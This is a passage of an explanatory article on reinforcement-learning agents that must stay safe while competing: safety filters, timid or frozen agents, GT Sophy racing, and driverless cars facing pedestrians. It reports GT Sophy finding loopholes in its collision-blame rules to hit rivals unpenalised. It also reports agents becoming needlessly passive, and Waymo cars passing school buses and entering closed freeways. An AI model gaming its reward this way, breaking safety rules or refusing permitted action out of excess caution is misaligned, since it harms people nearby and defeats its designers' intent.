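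*Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) applies a safety filter to the defender of a five-computer network. The defender had to keep at least three computers running and never let the attacker compromise or destroy both the database and the backup at once. The attacker could spread along the network's links and try to destroy a computer at most twice. Of the 50,000 states that didn't already break the defender's rules, the defender could guarantee safety from 23,730. Without the limit on destruction attempts, that number fell to 20,526, and the average share of the defender's actions that the filter allowed fell from 72 to 46 per cent.

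An agent that keeps to its safe set may look passive because its rule forbids the moves it doesn't make. A designer could recover some of the ground the agent gives up by showing that real opponents can't do everything the calculation allows for, such as charge at 2 m/s.

With three or more agents, the constraints can conflict, because moving away from one neighbour may mean moving towards another. Choi and colleagues give an example with three air taxis in which any two could avoid a collision by themselves, but the three together couldn't keep the required distance, although all of them tried. Researchers call this a leaky corner. Such conflicts can also cause gridlock, in which agents block one another and none can continue its task. Roboticists call a related failure in crowds the freezing robot problem.

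To reduce such conflicts, Choi and colleagues penalised an agent in training when two or more others were nearby and closing in, but not when only one was. They also trained the agents with the safety filter that they would use later. In a simulation of eight air taxis merging into one corridor, the mean travel time was 451 seconds, compared with 676 for agents trained without either measure, and near-collisions were rarer. In a test with three real drones, the group flew through two shared waypoints in 13 seconds. A group that had trained without the filter but flew with it took 25 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint that others were using and that drone had to make a second pass. All these agents cooperated on safety, so the results don't show how the method would cope with a rival that crowded them on purpose.

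### When early crashes teach the wrong lesson

Even a moderate penalty can stop an agent that hasn't yet learned to play well. At a weight of 10 in the advance-or-hold game, a skilled agent makes contact in 5 per cent of its advances on a holder and gains an average of 0.5 per advance. A beginner that made contact in 15 per cent would lose an average of 0.5 per advance, so it would learn to hold. It would then miss the practice that would reduce its contact risk, and wouldn't discover that it could gain by advancing.

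Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, link this problem to primacy bias, the lasting influence of early experience on a learning agent. They trained an agent to cross a small island on a grid. Stepping into the water brought a penalty and ended the attempt, and only reaching the goal brought a reward. After early failures, the agent gave every square a similarly low value. It couldn't stand still, so it moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. A second agent, which also received its distance from the nearest water, learned which squares were risky and reached the goal. Both agents faced the same penalties, so the penalties alone can't explain the first agent's caution.

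The evidence from a second experiment is less clear. Mani and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to turn a pen, and counted each drop as a violation. As they lowered the permitted average number of drops, the hand dropped the pen less often but also turned it less well. At a limit of 0.01, it didn't move. They attribute this to early penalties, but they varied the limit, and a limit that strict might have produced the same result without any lasting effect of early experience.

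One possible remedy is to reset the agent during training so that it can forget its early failures. When Mani and colleagues tried this, the agent failed far more often and performed little better. Adding a second neural network worked better. It learned to predict how many steps away the next violation was and passed the prediction to the agent. In a driving simulator, adding this network raised one standard method's success rate from 9 to 47 per cent and reduced its total collision cost during training by about a quarter. The results varied widely between training runs.

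A safety filter can help by preventing the crashes. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to cross a frozen lake, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into a hole. It stayed in the safe area near its start when trained without a filter, but learned to cross when a filter blocked dangerous moves during training.

Other methods let the agent violate safety constraints early in training. Choi and colleagues left the filter off for the first half of training, then switched it on and gradually increased the required distance between agents. Patel and Truong's method also tolerates early violations. In their speed tasks, its worst average constraint cost during training was 231, compared with 2 for the standard Lagrangian method, but it earned more reward over the first million steps (1,221 compared with 881). This trade-off is easier to accept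 in simulation than on a real robot.

None of these experiments had an opponent that was trying to win. The evidence that early crashes cause passivity in contests is thinner. Wu and colleagues report that agents that had to learn their safety limits by failing often became overly conservative in individual training runs, but they didn't test the cause separately.

### Why self-play hides the weakness

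Developers often test a competitive agent against copies of itself, but in a symmetric zero-sum game the average score from this test doesn't measure how well the agent plays. Any agent averages 0 against its own copy, because whatever one copy wins the other loses. In the advance-or-hold game, an agent with a penalty weight above 20 would pass the test. It and its copy never touch, so they commit no violations, and their average score of 0 equals the value of the game. Against an opponent that always advances, however, the same agent loses 1 point per round, so its exploitability is 1, the highest possible in this game.

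A low number of violations can also be misleading, since an agent that stays away from its opponent has few chances to break a rule. Even an agent that never breaks a rule can defend poorly. Hsain and Almuhammadi trained attackers and defenders on several versions of their network, with a filter that prevented every violation. The defender kept an average of 22.7 per cent of the computers clean and in service in a version where most of them were directly linked to one another, and 80.7 per cent in a version without a forgotten shortcut into the network. The layout caused that difference, and the defender wasn't necessarily timid in either case, but a tester who looked only at violations would have rated the two defences as equal.

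To find timid play, a tester needs opponents that lack the agent's caution, such as one that always advances and one trained to beat the agent. The tester should also vary how close the opponent stands, because an agent with a weight of 10 advances normally until the opponent gets close. The tester should count both violations and how often the agent contests when its rules allow it to. Wu and colleagues selected their agents by self-play results, but then estimated each one's exploitability by matching it against agents trained by other methods.

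## Can a robot stay safe and still win against an aggressive opponent?

Wu and colleagues tested this with four-legged robots, and their answer is a qualified yes. Their best robot, which trained with a safety filter from the start, won about three-quarters of its simulated games against a pool of rivals, some of them reckless. Robots that got the same filter only after training became safer in most cases, but they didn't win much more often, and some won far less. In these simulated games, though, opponents also lost if they broke a safety rule, so none was entirely free of the limits.

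### The touchdown game and its fouls

In the symmetric version of the game, two robots start at opposite ends of a field 5.2 m long and 3 m wide, and each tries to be first to reach the line at the other's end. In the asymmetric version, an attacker has to reach a line before time runs out, and a defender has to stop it. In both versions, a robot that breaks one of the safety rules described earlier loses immediately.

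A collision involves both robots, so the rules have to decide which one loses. Wu and colleagues blame the robot moving faster towards the other. If one robot approaches at 1 m/s and the other at 0.8 m/s, the first loses, but if it brakes to 0.5 m/s just before contact, the second loses instead. An opponent could therefore try to draw a robot into a foul by charging at it and braking late. A robot that stands still never takes the blame, so it has an incentive to do so even when that gives up the line.

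RoboCup SSL, a football league for small robots, also compares speeds, but its rules allow shared blame. A crash counts as a foul if the robots close on each other at more than 1.5 m/s. The faster robot is normally at fault, but if their speeds differ by less than 0.3 m/s, both are. The robots approaching at 1 and 0.8 m/s would both commit a foul. The punishment for fouls is also lighter. A team's third foul brings a yellow card, which removes one of its robots for two minutes.

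Wu and colleagues need a single culprit for their mathematics, because the game would no longer be zero-sum if both robots could lose.

### Learning to stay safe before learning to win

Their method, Safety to Competence (S2C), has two stages. In the first, the robot practises only staying safe, not scoring touchdowns, against a simulated adversary that learns to make it fall, leave the field or collide. This produces a fallback policy, which steers the robot out of danger, and a critic, a neural network that estimates whether the robot can stay safe after a given action, whatever the opponent does. Together they form the safety filter. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) had already used game-theoretic training to build a filter for legged robots.

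In the second stage, the robot learns the game with the filter between its policy and its legs. Many times a second, the policy proposes movements for the twelve leg joints. If the critic rates the proposal safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it searches for the nearest action that the critic rates safe, and if it finds none, it uses the fallback policy.

The policy receives no penalty for triggering the filter and no description of how it works. But if the filter keeps turning lunges at the opponent into braking, lunging doesn't score, and the policy learns to try something else. The same filter stays on when the robot competes. Wu and colleagues also trained the policy against earlier versions of the policies in about a third of its training games, to stop it from specialising against one rival.

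Feints and sudden stop-and-turn moves appeared earlier in training with the filter than without it. Wu and colleagues think this is because the filter prevents crashes, so the robot can spend its practice on tactics.

### What the theorem rules out

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a single agent that learns to act optimally behind a perfect safety filter gets as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the safety rules. A perfect filter blocks every action after which the agent could no longer guarantee its safety, and allows all others.

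Wu and colleagues extend the result to two-player zero-sum games. If both players train behind perfect filters and reach a Nash equilibrium, neither can gain by switching to another safe policy. Such a policy would propose only safe actions, and the filter would let all of them through, so the switch would gain the player just as much in the filtered game. But in an equilibrium of that game, nobody can gain by switching. An opponent that also plays safe therefore cannot exploit either player.

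The proof depends on the filter blocking only unsafe moves. If it also blocked some safe moves in training, an opponent without that filter could use them, and the robot might have no good response.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem only considers safe opponents. Suppose the best safe attacker scores against a certain defender in half of its games, while a reckless attacker sprints for the line, falling in 20 per cent of games and scoring in the rest. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because no safe policy could include the sprint. A perfect filter would still prevent the defender from falling or causing a collision against this attacker, but the defender could still lose.

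### A tournament with eight baselines

Wu and colleagues compared S2C with four other ways of training a safe robot. Early termination ends a training game as soon as the robot breaks a rule. The reward-penalty method subtracts points for each violation. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) restricts each policy update to keep expected violations within a limit. The fourth is a Lagrangian method. They also tested each of the four with S2C's filter added after training, making eight baselines in total.

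They trained each method five times from different random starting points. In the symmetric game, each method played 3,900 games against each of the other eight, or 31,200 in all. The table gives average percentages for both versions of the game. A safe game is one without a safety violation.

| Method | Symmetric: won | Symmetric: safe | Asymmetric: won | Asymmetric: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
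| S2C | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
| Early termination | 56.0 | 84.2 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| Early termination, filter added | 51.3 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 69.1 |
| Reward penalty | 52.8 | 75.9 | 51.4 | 68.9 |
| Reward penalty, filter added | 53.5 | 89.2 | 41.6 | 76.6 |
| CPO | 37.6 | 65.3 | 22.3 | 46.9 |
| CPO, filter added | 40.5 | 84.3 | 30.6 | 71.4 |
| Lagrangian | 37.2 | 69.1 | 63.0 | 67.6 |
| Lagrangian, filter added | 44.6 | 91.5 | 49.5 | 75.7 |

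S2C won most often in both versions, but its average lead of 9.4 points over early termination in the asymmetric game is less certain than it appears. Early termination's results had a standard deviation of 12.5 points across training runs, so its best runs may have come close to S2C. S2C's results varied much less, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points.

The game is symmetric and has a value of zero, so Wu and colleagues could estimate each method's exploitability from its worst match-up. The strongest opponent in the pool had a net win rate (its share of wins minus its share of losses) of 0.11 against S2C, or about 55 wins in 100 games if there were no draws. Against the baselines, the strongest opponents had net win rates of 0.54 to 0.75, or 77 to 88 wins in 100 on the same assumption. Nobody trained an opponent to beat S2C, so its true exploitability could be well above 0.11.

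The pool included unfiltered agents, which the theorem doesn't cover, and S2C also did well against them. This is the study's best evidence about reckless opponents. But these agents played under the same rules as S2C and lost whenever they were at fault. The tournament didn't include an opponent that could ram the robot and keep playing, which would be a harder test.

### Why adding the filter later doesn't work as well

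The comparison with the Lagrangian method shows most clearly that safety behaviour alone can't account for S2C's much higher win rate. With the same filter added, the Lagrangian agent had a slightly higher safe rate than S2C in the symmetric game, 91.5 per cent against 90.0, but won only 44.6 per cent of its games, 32 percentage points less than S2C.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to how the agents learned. A policy trained without the filter keeps choosing moves that the filter rejects, and the filter selects replacements for safety, not for scoring. Oh and colleagues describe earlier studies in which this mismatch made a controller oscillate, as the policy pushed towards a limit and the filter pushed it back.

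Wu and colleagues' report that adding the filter changed the baselines' win rates by at most 7.4 points holds only for the symmetric game. In the asymmetric game, the win rate fell from 68.1 to 46.0 per cent for early termination, from 63.0 to 49.5 for the Lagrangian method, and from 51.4 to 41.6 for the reward-penalty method. Only CPO's win rate improved, from a very low start. Early termination became no safer, as its safe rate went from 69.7 to 69.1 per cent. The asymmetric game brings the players into close contact more often, which probably gives the filter more occasions to interrupt.

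Adding a safety filter to a competitive agent that has already been trained may take away much of its skill. The developer would have to retrain the agent with the filter on to find out how much of that skill it could recover.

### Ten trials in each role against a human

Wu and colleagues then had a human play the asymmetric game against real robots. They tested S2C and the four baselines without added filters, with ten trials in each role.

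| Method | Robot attacks: scored | Robot attacks: safe | Robot defends: stopped the human | Robot defends: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Early termination | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Reward penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| CPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

CPO trained the passive defender described earlier, but the attacker it trained broke a rule in all ten trials, so the method didn't make robots cautious in general.

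The sample is too small to rank the better methods. Seven successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 35 to 93 per cent. S2C's lead over CPO is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but as a defender it beat early termination by only one trial.

The robots also faced only one human opponent, who didn't move the same way against all of them. When the human attacked, their peak speed averaged 2.40 m/s against S2C and 1.30 m/s against CPO. Wu and colleagues think this shows that S2C faced the hardest opposition, which would make its results more impressive. It may also mean that the human had no need to hurry against a robot that wasn't defending. Either way, the five methods didn't face the same test, and a different human might have found other weaknesses.

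The filter was imperfect. S2C had violations in 10 per cent of symmetric games and 12 per cent of asymmetric ones in simulation, and in three of its twenty trials with the human. Its critic, a neural network trained on examples, sometimes misjudges what is safe. In the single-agent experiments by Oh and colleagues, a filter that relied on a learned critic also let some violations through. A second filter simulated the next stretch of movement and checked that the car could still reach a safe state, such as a standstill. It allowed no violations in any training run. Wu and colleagues leave open how exploitable an agent becomes when its filter is only approximately right.

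### How Gran Turismo Sophy became too timid, then too aggressive

Sony AI had faced the same problem a few years earlier in a racing game, and used penalties instead of a filter. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent that learned to race against some of the world's best players. Racing etiquette allows some contact between cars, and human stewards decide which collisions deserve a penalty. Their judgements depend on context, so the developers couldn't simply write them into the reward.

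Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes a racing agent that at first lost reward for every collision, whoever caused it. The agent braked when other cars were near and gave way when they approached, and the developers worried that opponents would learn to exploit this. To see the effect more clearly, they trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove round the track alone.

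Part of the trouble was that an opponent could reduce the agent's reward just by driving into it, so the developers tried to penalise only the collisions the agent caused. They wrote several rules for assigning blame, but under each one the agent found ways to hit other cars without triggering the penalty. Just over a week before its first public match, in July 2021, it was shoving opponents aside and blocking them so hard that test drivers expected the stewards to disqualify it.

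The final reward combined both approaches. A small penalty for any collision closed the loopholes. A second penalty, for hitting a car from behind, grew with the square of the difference in speed. On the fastest track, a third penalty applied to collisions that were probably the agent's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight. Wurman and colleagues had found that raising the general penalty on that track made the agent "very timid".

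The penalty for any collision had originally made the agent timid, but it did less harm later. Sony AI says this is because the agent had become better at driving close to other cars and trained against better opponents. The first reason fits the advance-or-hold game, where a skilled agent can still advance under a penalty that stops an unskilled one.

In a separate test, the developers varied the training opponents, with five training runs for each group. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when they met other opponents. Agents that trained against accident-prone opponents learned that being near another car usually ended in a crash, so they kept away and raced poorly. Sony AI calls this "learned helplessness". Training against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents gave the best speed and conduct.

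Training only against copies of itself also prepared the agent poorly. A human may brake for a corner slightly earlier than a copy would, and an agent that doesn't expect this hits the car from behind and is penalised. Wurman and colleagues point out that in chess or Go, one player's mistake can't get the other player penalised.

GT Sophy's team lost to four human drivers by 86 points to 70 in July and won the October rematch by 104 to 52. The final set of penalties used in training was largely in place by July. Between the matches, the developers enlarged the network, changed the training and improved the mix of opponents, so the penalties alone can't explain the improvement. In October, the cars used a special policy for the crowded start on the fastest track, then switched to a more competitive one after 2,100 metres. The stewards still gave GT Sophy two penalties for excessive contact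 on that track.

### Racing against reckless drivers

Later work supports the importance of training against opponents. In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025), a small real race car trained against opponents had an overtaking rate of 87 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for one trained only to race.

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced drones at up to 22 m/s. They treated safety as a soft constraint, with reward penalties for collisions and for flying too close to a rival, and used no safety filter. The learning drone raced earlier versions of itself three-quarters of the time. Otherwise its opponents came from a pool of twenty other policies, four of which had learned to fly as fast as possible and ignored everyone else. GT Sophy's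 developers had seen agents become timid when they trained almost entirely against aggressive opponents. An agent that meets only a small share of reckless rivals in training may learn to cope with them without learning to keep away from everyone.

When copies of the same policy raced each other in groups of up to eight, the drones trained this way crashed in 23 per cent of cases on average, compared with 78 per cent for drones that ignored their rivals. The safer drones were only slightly slower, averaging 4.96 seconds a lap in four-drone simulated races, against 4.93 for the others. A larger penalty for flying close would have made them safer but slower.

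In five real one-on-one races against a Swiss national champion, the drone finished every time, while the human completed 53 per cent of the distance on average. The pilot explained that falling behind early forces human racers onto riskier lines. The aggressive opponent lost mostly because of his own risky flying, though five races against one pilot are a small sample.

Yet in the simulated four-drone races, which mixed policies from different training methods, the reckless drones took the largest share of first places. They failed to finish most of their races but often won when they survived. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that recklessness may be the better strategy if only first place counts, while any scoring that rewards regular finishing favours the safer drones. The reckless attacker in the touchdown example benefits in the same way. Whether a safe agent can stay cautious and still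 win depends partly on how much its rival loses by crashing.

Racing rules can also restrict one driver for the other's benefit. *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing* (Prignoli, Borrelli and colleagues, 2025) models a rule that gives an attacker the right of way once it is close enough behind a defender and far enough to one side. The defender must then leave room on that side if there was room when the attacker gained the right of way, but the attacker is still responsible for avoiding a collision. *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (2025) adds a rule against blocking twice within a set time. Prignoli and colleagues built a planner for the attacker that predicts how the defender will move under the right-of-way rule and chooses its line accordingly. In simulation, it overtook more effectively than planners that ignored the rule or assumed the defender wouldn't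 react, without breaking any rules.

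## What happens on roads when people know a car will always yield?

Cars and pedestrians compete for the same street space, even though traffic has no winner. A driverless car that must never risk hitting anyone can get stuck. Sometimes it finds no way through, although people would have made room. At other times, people hold it up because they know it will stop.

### Why robots freeze in crowds

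Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the first failure, the freezing robot problem, in 2010. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), Trautman explains that once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner rates every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours.

The planner predicts where each person will walk and treats those places as blocked. Its predictions become less certain further into the future, so the blocked area around each person grows until no gap is left and the robot freezes. Even a robot that knew everyone's exact path could freeze if it had no model of how people and robots cooperate, according to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018).

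Suppose a robot 60 cm wide meets two people walking side by side, 40 cm apart. If the planner predicts that they will walk straight ahead, it finds no path between them. But people in crowds make room for each other. If each moves 20 cm aside, the robot has 10 cm to spare on either side. A planner that models mutual avoidance predicts that they will move as the robot approaches, so the robot keeps going.

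This remedy works only if people are willing to make room. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, use the term "freezing robot problem" differently, for cases where people have learned that a robot always stops and so push in front of it. Predicting their movements better would not help the robot, because they aren't going to give way.

### Crossing the street with impunity

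In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), environmental studies researcher Adam Millard-Ball analysed this situation as a game of Chicken at a crosswalk. He imagines the year 2050, when driverless cars are everywhere and city centres are gridlocked.

A pedestrian at a crosswalk without a signal weighs the time saved by crossing now against the chance that the next driver won't stop. Drivers rarely want to hit anyone, but a few are distracted or drunk, and that risk keeps people on the kerb unless they know the car will always stop. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* summarises the model's prediction that pedestrians can step out with impunity and the cars lose time. Millard-Ball compares riding in such a car to riding through a street full of unsupervised small children.

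The game isn't zero-sum, so the city doesn't necessarily lose when passengers do. Millard-Ball thinks driverless cars could encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking. He also expects slow journeys to make the cars less attractive, which could hold back their adoption.

The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* points out that the prediction depends on people recognising a driverless car. In the earlier game of Chicken, going straight was worthwhile if the other side was less than 10 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose those payoffs apply here, human drivers fail to stop 15 per cent of the time, and driverless cars always stop. A pedestrian who can tell the cars apart will step out only in front of driverless ones. A pedestrian who can't will step out in front of any car once more than a third are driverless, because the average risk is then below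 10 per cent. Driverless cars could therefore lead people to step out in front of human drivers who might not stop.

*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models a cyclist at a zebra crossing, where the rules give cyclists priority only if they get off and walk. The cyclist gains 20 points for riding across when the car stops, and loses 500 in a collision. In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, a cyclist facing a human driver rides across about 6 per cent of the time, and the driver keeps going about 3 per cent of the time. A driverless car in the model always does best by stopping, so a cyclist who recognises one rides across every time.

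The percentages depend on payoffs that Michieli and Badia chose themselves. In their simulations, collisions became rarer as the share of driverless cars rose, even though cyclists grew bolder. The cars' caution therefore worked as intended, but it made them lose priority.

### Sequential Chicken, turn by turn

In the standard game of Chicken, each player decides once, but a car and a pedestrian can watch each other and adjust as they approach. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models this as a series of small games called Sequential Chicken.

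The model divides each side's path to the meeting point into squares. On each turn, both sides choose at the same time whether to go slow (one square) or fast (two squares). If they start level and make the same choice, they stay level. If only one slows, both go fast from then on, and the one that didn't slow passes first. If they are still level when they reach the meeting point, they crash.

All losses are in seconds. Slowing loses a little time, and a crash counts as the number of seconds a person would give up to avoid it. A program can then solve the game backwards from the meeting point, using the result of each later turn to find the best choice on the turn before.

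A simplified version of one turn shows how this works. Suppose slowing costs d seconds, and still being level after the turn costs each side K seconds on average. Let p be the probability that the other side slows. Going fast leaves the two level only if the other side also goes fast, so it costs an average of (1 − p)K. Slowing costs d + pK. In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, these costs are equal, which gives

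p = 1/2 − d/(2K)

Far from the meeting point, K is small because the two sides still have several chances to break the tie. If d is 1 second and K is 1.25 seconds, each side has a 10 per cent chance of slowing. On the last turn, K is the full penalty for a crash. If that is 100 seconds, each side has a 49.5 per cent chance of slowing. Both sides therefore become more likely to yield as they get closer, but a small chance always remains that neither will.

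A car that always slows doesn't play this equilibrium. The pedestrian can go fast every time at no risk, and the car loses d seconds in each encounter. If pedestrians keep arriving, the car may never get through.

A car gives pedestrians a reason to wait only if it makes stepping out worse for them, on average, than waiting. Suppose a pedestrian loses 1 second by waiting and considers a collision as bad as losing a million seconds. The car then needs to keep going just over one in a million times that someone steps out. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance." It would be very effective if people believed it, but a large fleet would eventually have to carry it out, and few regulators would accept a car programmed to hit people, however rarely.

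A smaller penalty could replace the risk of a collision as a deterrent. Camara and Fox point out that a driver who deliberately passes close to a pedestrian is telling them to yield, while one who keeps a larger distance is inviting them to cross. If a pedestrian dislikes a close pass as much as losing 3 seconds, and waiting takes 1 second, the car has to pass close in more than a third of the cases where someone presses on to make waiting the better choice. The car would have to carry out this threat far more often than a threat of collision, but doing so needn't injure anyone. Fox and colleagues also suggested mounting small water pistols on the car.

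This approach keeps the limit on collisions but relaxes the limit on how close the car may come to people. The two limits are partly linked, because passing close leaves less room to brake if someone stumbles or the car's distance estimate is wrong.

### A trial with a real car

Soni and Fox tested Sequential Chicken with OpenPodcar2, a small driverless vehicle that carries one passenger. Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed its path 20 times. Every half-second, the controller estimated when the car and the pedestrian would each reach the point where their paths crossed. If they would arrive too close together for one to pass clear of the other, the controller used Sequential Chicken to decide whether the car should keep its speed or halve it.

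Because the car must never hit anyone, Soni and Fox capped its speed at 0.2 m/s, about a seventh of normal walking pace. They also slowed the volunteers by having them place one foot on each floor tile. A safety passenger held down a handle throughout and could cut the motors at once by letting go. The volunteers knew about the passenger and were told that an emergency stop would count as their "death" and a failed crossing.

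The car and the pedestrian were on course to collide in 572 of the 5,773 recorded moments. Pedestrians went first in 57 per cent of these conflicts and the car in 43 per cent. Those shares are a poor measure of how well the car competed, because the experimenter moved the car's starting point closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost, to produce more conflicts.

Hardly any pedestrians had slowed for the car at 4 m from the meeting point, but nearly all had by the end, and the rise in between closely followed the model. The model fit worse within the last metre. It predicts that about half of the pedestrians who get that far will slow on a given turn, but almost all of them did.

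Soni and Fox then estimated how much time the pedestrians would give up to avoid a crash, and only 3 seconds best explained their choices. The car's controller had assumed 100 seconds, and Soni and Fox would expect something like millions of seconds for a real collision. The low figure may reflect the discomfort of a near miss, since the model counts being in the same square as a crash even without contact. The volunteers may also have seen little danger in a very slow car with someone ready to stop it.

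The safety passenger made three emergency stops. The volunteers said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger, and that they would have been less aggressive if no one had been there to stop the car. These are only three cases, but they fit Millard-Ball's prediction that people behave more aggressively when they know something will stop the car.

All the volunteers faced the same controller, with no comparison group facing a car that always yielded, so the trial can't show how much time the threat of not yielding saved. It does show that people will often give way to a driverless car that sometimes keeps going, at least at very low speeds.

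### Waymo becomes "confidently assertive"

Commercial driverless cars have also become less deferential. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes the change at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose cars were known for years in San Francisco for their politeness. If a Waymo and another car reached a stop sign together, the Waymo waited. Drivers trying to get around a car turning left could count on a Waymo to let them in. One regular passenger avoided taking Waymos downtown after one sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

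These accounts suggest that other drivers could cut in front of a Waymo safely, but they don't show how often drivers did so on purpose. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic as a whole. The company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which Ludwick called necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco.

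Part of the change concerned conflicts between traffic rules. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, but a delivery truck stopped in the lane can make it impossible to obey both rules. Ludwick said a human would go around the truck, and that Waymo's cars now do this too.

Other changes resemble the small social penalties Camara and Fox describe. The passenger who had avoided downtown trips said Waymos now get closer to other cars than a human driver would. A pedestrian said one started accelerating as soon as he passed in front of it. Neither described a car failing to stop for someone in its way. A car can take gaps sooner and still brake for a person in the road, so the new style may discourage casual queue-jumping without stopping anyone determined to block the car.

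### School buses, closed freeways and crash rates

Some Waymo cars were breaking traffic rules during the same period. Police in San Bruno, California, stopped one in September 2025 after watching it make an illegal U-turn, according to Bindley. Ludwick wouldn't comment on specific incidents.

A more serious problem involved school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, covers 3,067 vehicles. Some had stopped or slowed for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, then driven on before they were allowed to. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations, all from 25 September to 14 November 2025, before its public statement about assertiveness. None of the violations led to a collision.

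The report traces the fault to a feature meant to stop the cars from impeding buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then wrongly calculated that they were in the bus's way and moved out of it. The feature had the same aim as assertive driving, which is to keep cautious cars from holding others up, but the report doesn't mention assertiveness.

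A year later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November 2026. The DMV's main reason was that the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Three Waymos had just driven into a closure on Highway 101, despite restrictions and corrections made after similar incidents in May. The DMV also cited a car that appeared to try to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

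None of these sources shows that the more assertive style caused the school-bus or freeway violations. Trying to pass the police could reflect impatience or a failure to recognise a traffic break. Wilkins argues in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively* that the new style weakens the company's case for safety, but this judgement about the style doesn't establish what went wrong at the buses or construction sites.

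Waymo's crash figures are much more favourable. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's calculation that its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 per cent. That implies about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering roughly 50 million driverless miles, also found that Waymo had far fewer crashes per million miles than human drivers (1.28 compared with 4.06), according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco.

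These totals don't show whether assertiveness made the cars safer or more dangerous. That would take a comparison of similar streets before and after the change. Crash rates also leave out violations that don't end in a crash, such as driving past a school bus while children may be crossing.

### Fines, fences and signals

A city could instead discourage people from obstructing cautious cars. Michieli and Badia add to their game new rules that favour the car and a fine of 15 points for crossing without priority. Cyclists then wait and driverless cars go.

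However, Michieli and Badia also raise the cyclist's payoff for waiting when the car stops, from 3 points to 15, because waiting is now the correct behaviour. With only the fine, riding across would still have earned 5 points and waiting 3, so cyclists would have kept riding. A fine alone would have to exceed 17 points to change their choice. Michieli and Badia also assume that every offender pays. If the police caught one in ten, a fine alone would have to exceed 170 points.

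Street design can reduce encounters between cars and pedestrians. Millard-Ball describes one approach that keeps cars moving by removing crosswalks, fencing off pavements and enforcing jaywalking laws more strictly. The opposite approach keeps cautious cars away from crowds, where they would be slow, by giving more streets to pedestrians and moving passenger drop-offs to the edges of busy commercial districts.

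Signals help when both sides mainly need to know who goes first. In the earlier game of Chicken, two drivers who chose at random averaged −0.1 each. A traffic light giving each driver priority half the time would raise both averages to 0. If one driver obeys the light, the other does best by obeying it too. But a pedestrian facing a car that always brakes can ignore a red light without being hit, so the light needs some enforcement.

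A display on the car has the same limitation. A message that the car is stopping can reassure a hesitant pedestrian, but if the car always stops, a message that it won't is a bluff, and people can find that out by stepping into the road. Fox and colleagues also propose radio links and virtual currencies to help vehicles negotiate. A car with passengers in a hurry might then pay another to give way, which would compensate the cautious car for its lost time. Pedestrians would need some way to take part, and they could still cross without paying.

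## Can an opponent discover and exploit a weakness it was never told about?

Pedestrians can take advantage of a driverless car once they know it will stop, but an opponent can also discover an agent's habits by playing against it many times and repeating whatever works. Learning programs have beaten simulated robots and the strongest Go programs this way, exploiting weaknesses that ordinary play hadn't revealed.

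### How to train an adversarial policy

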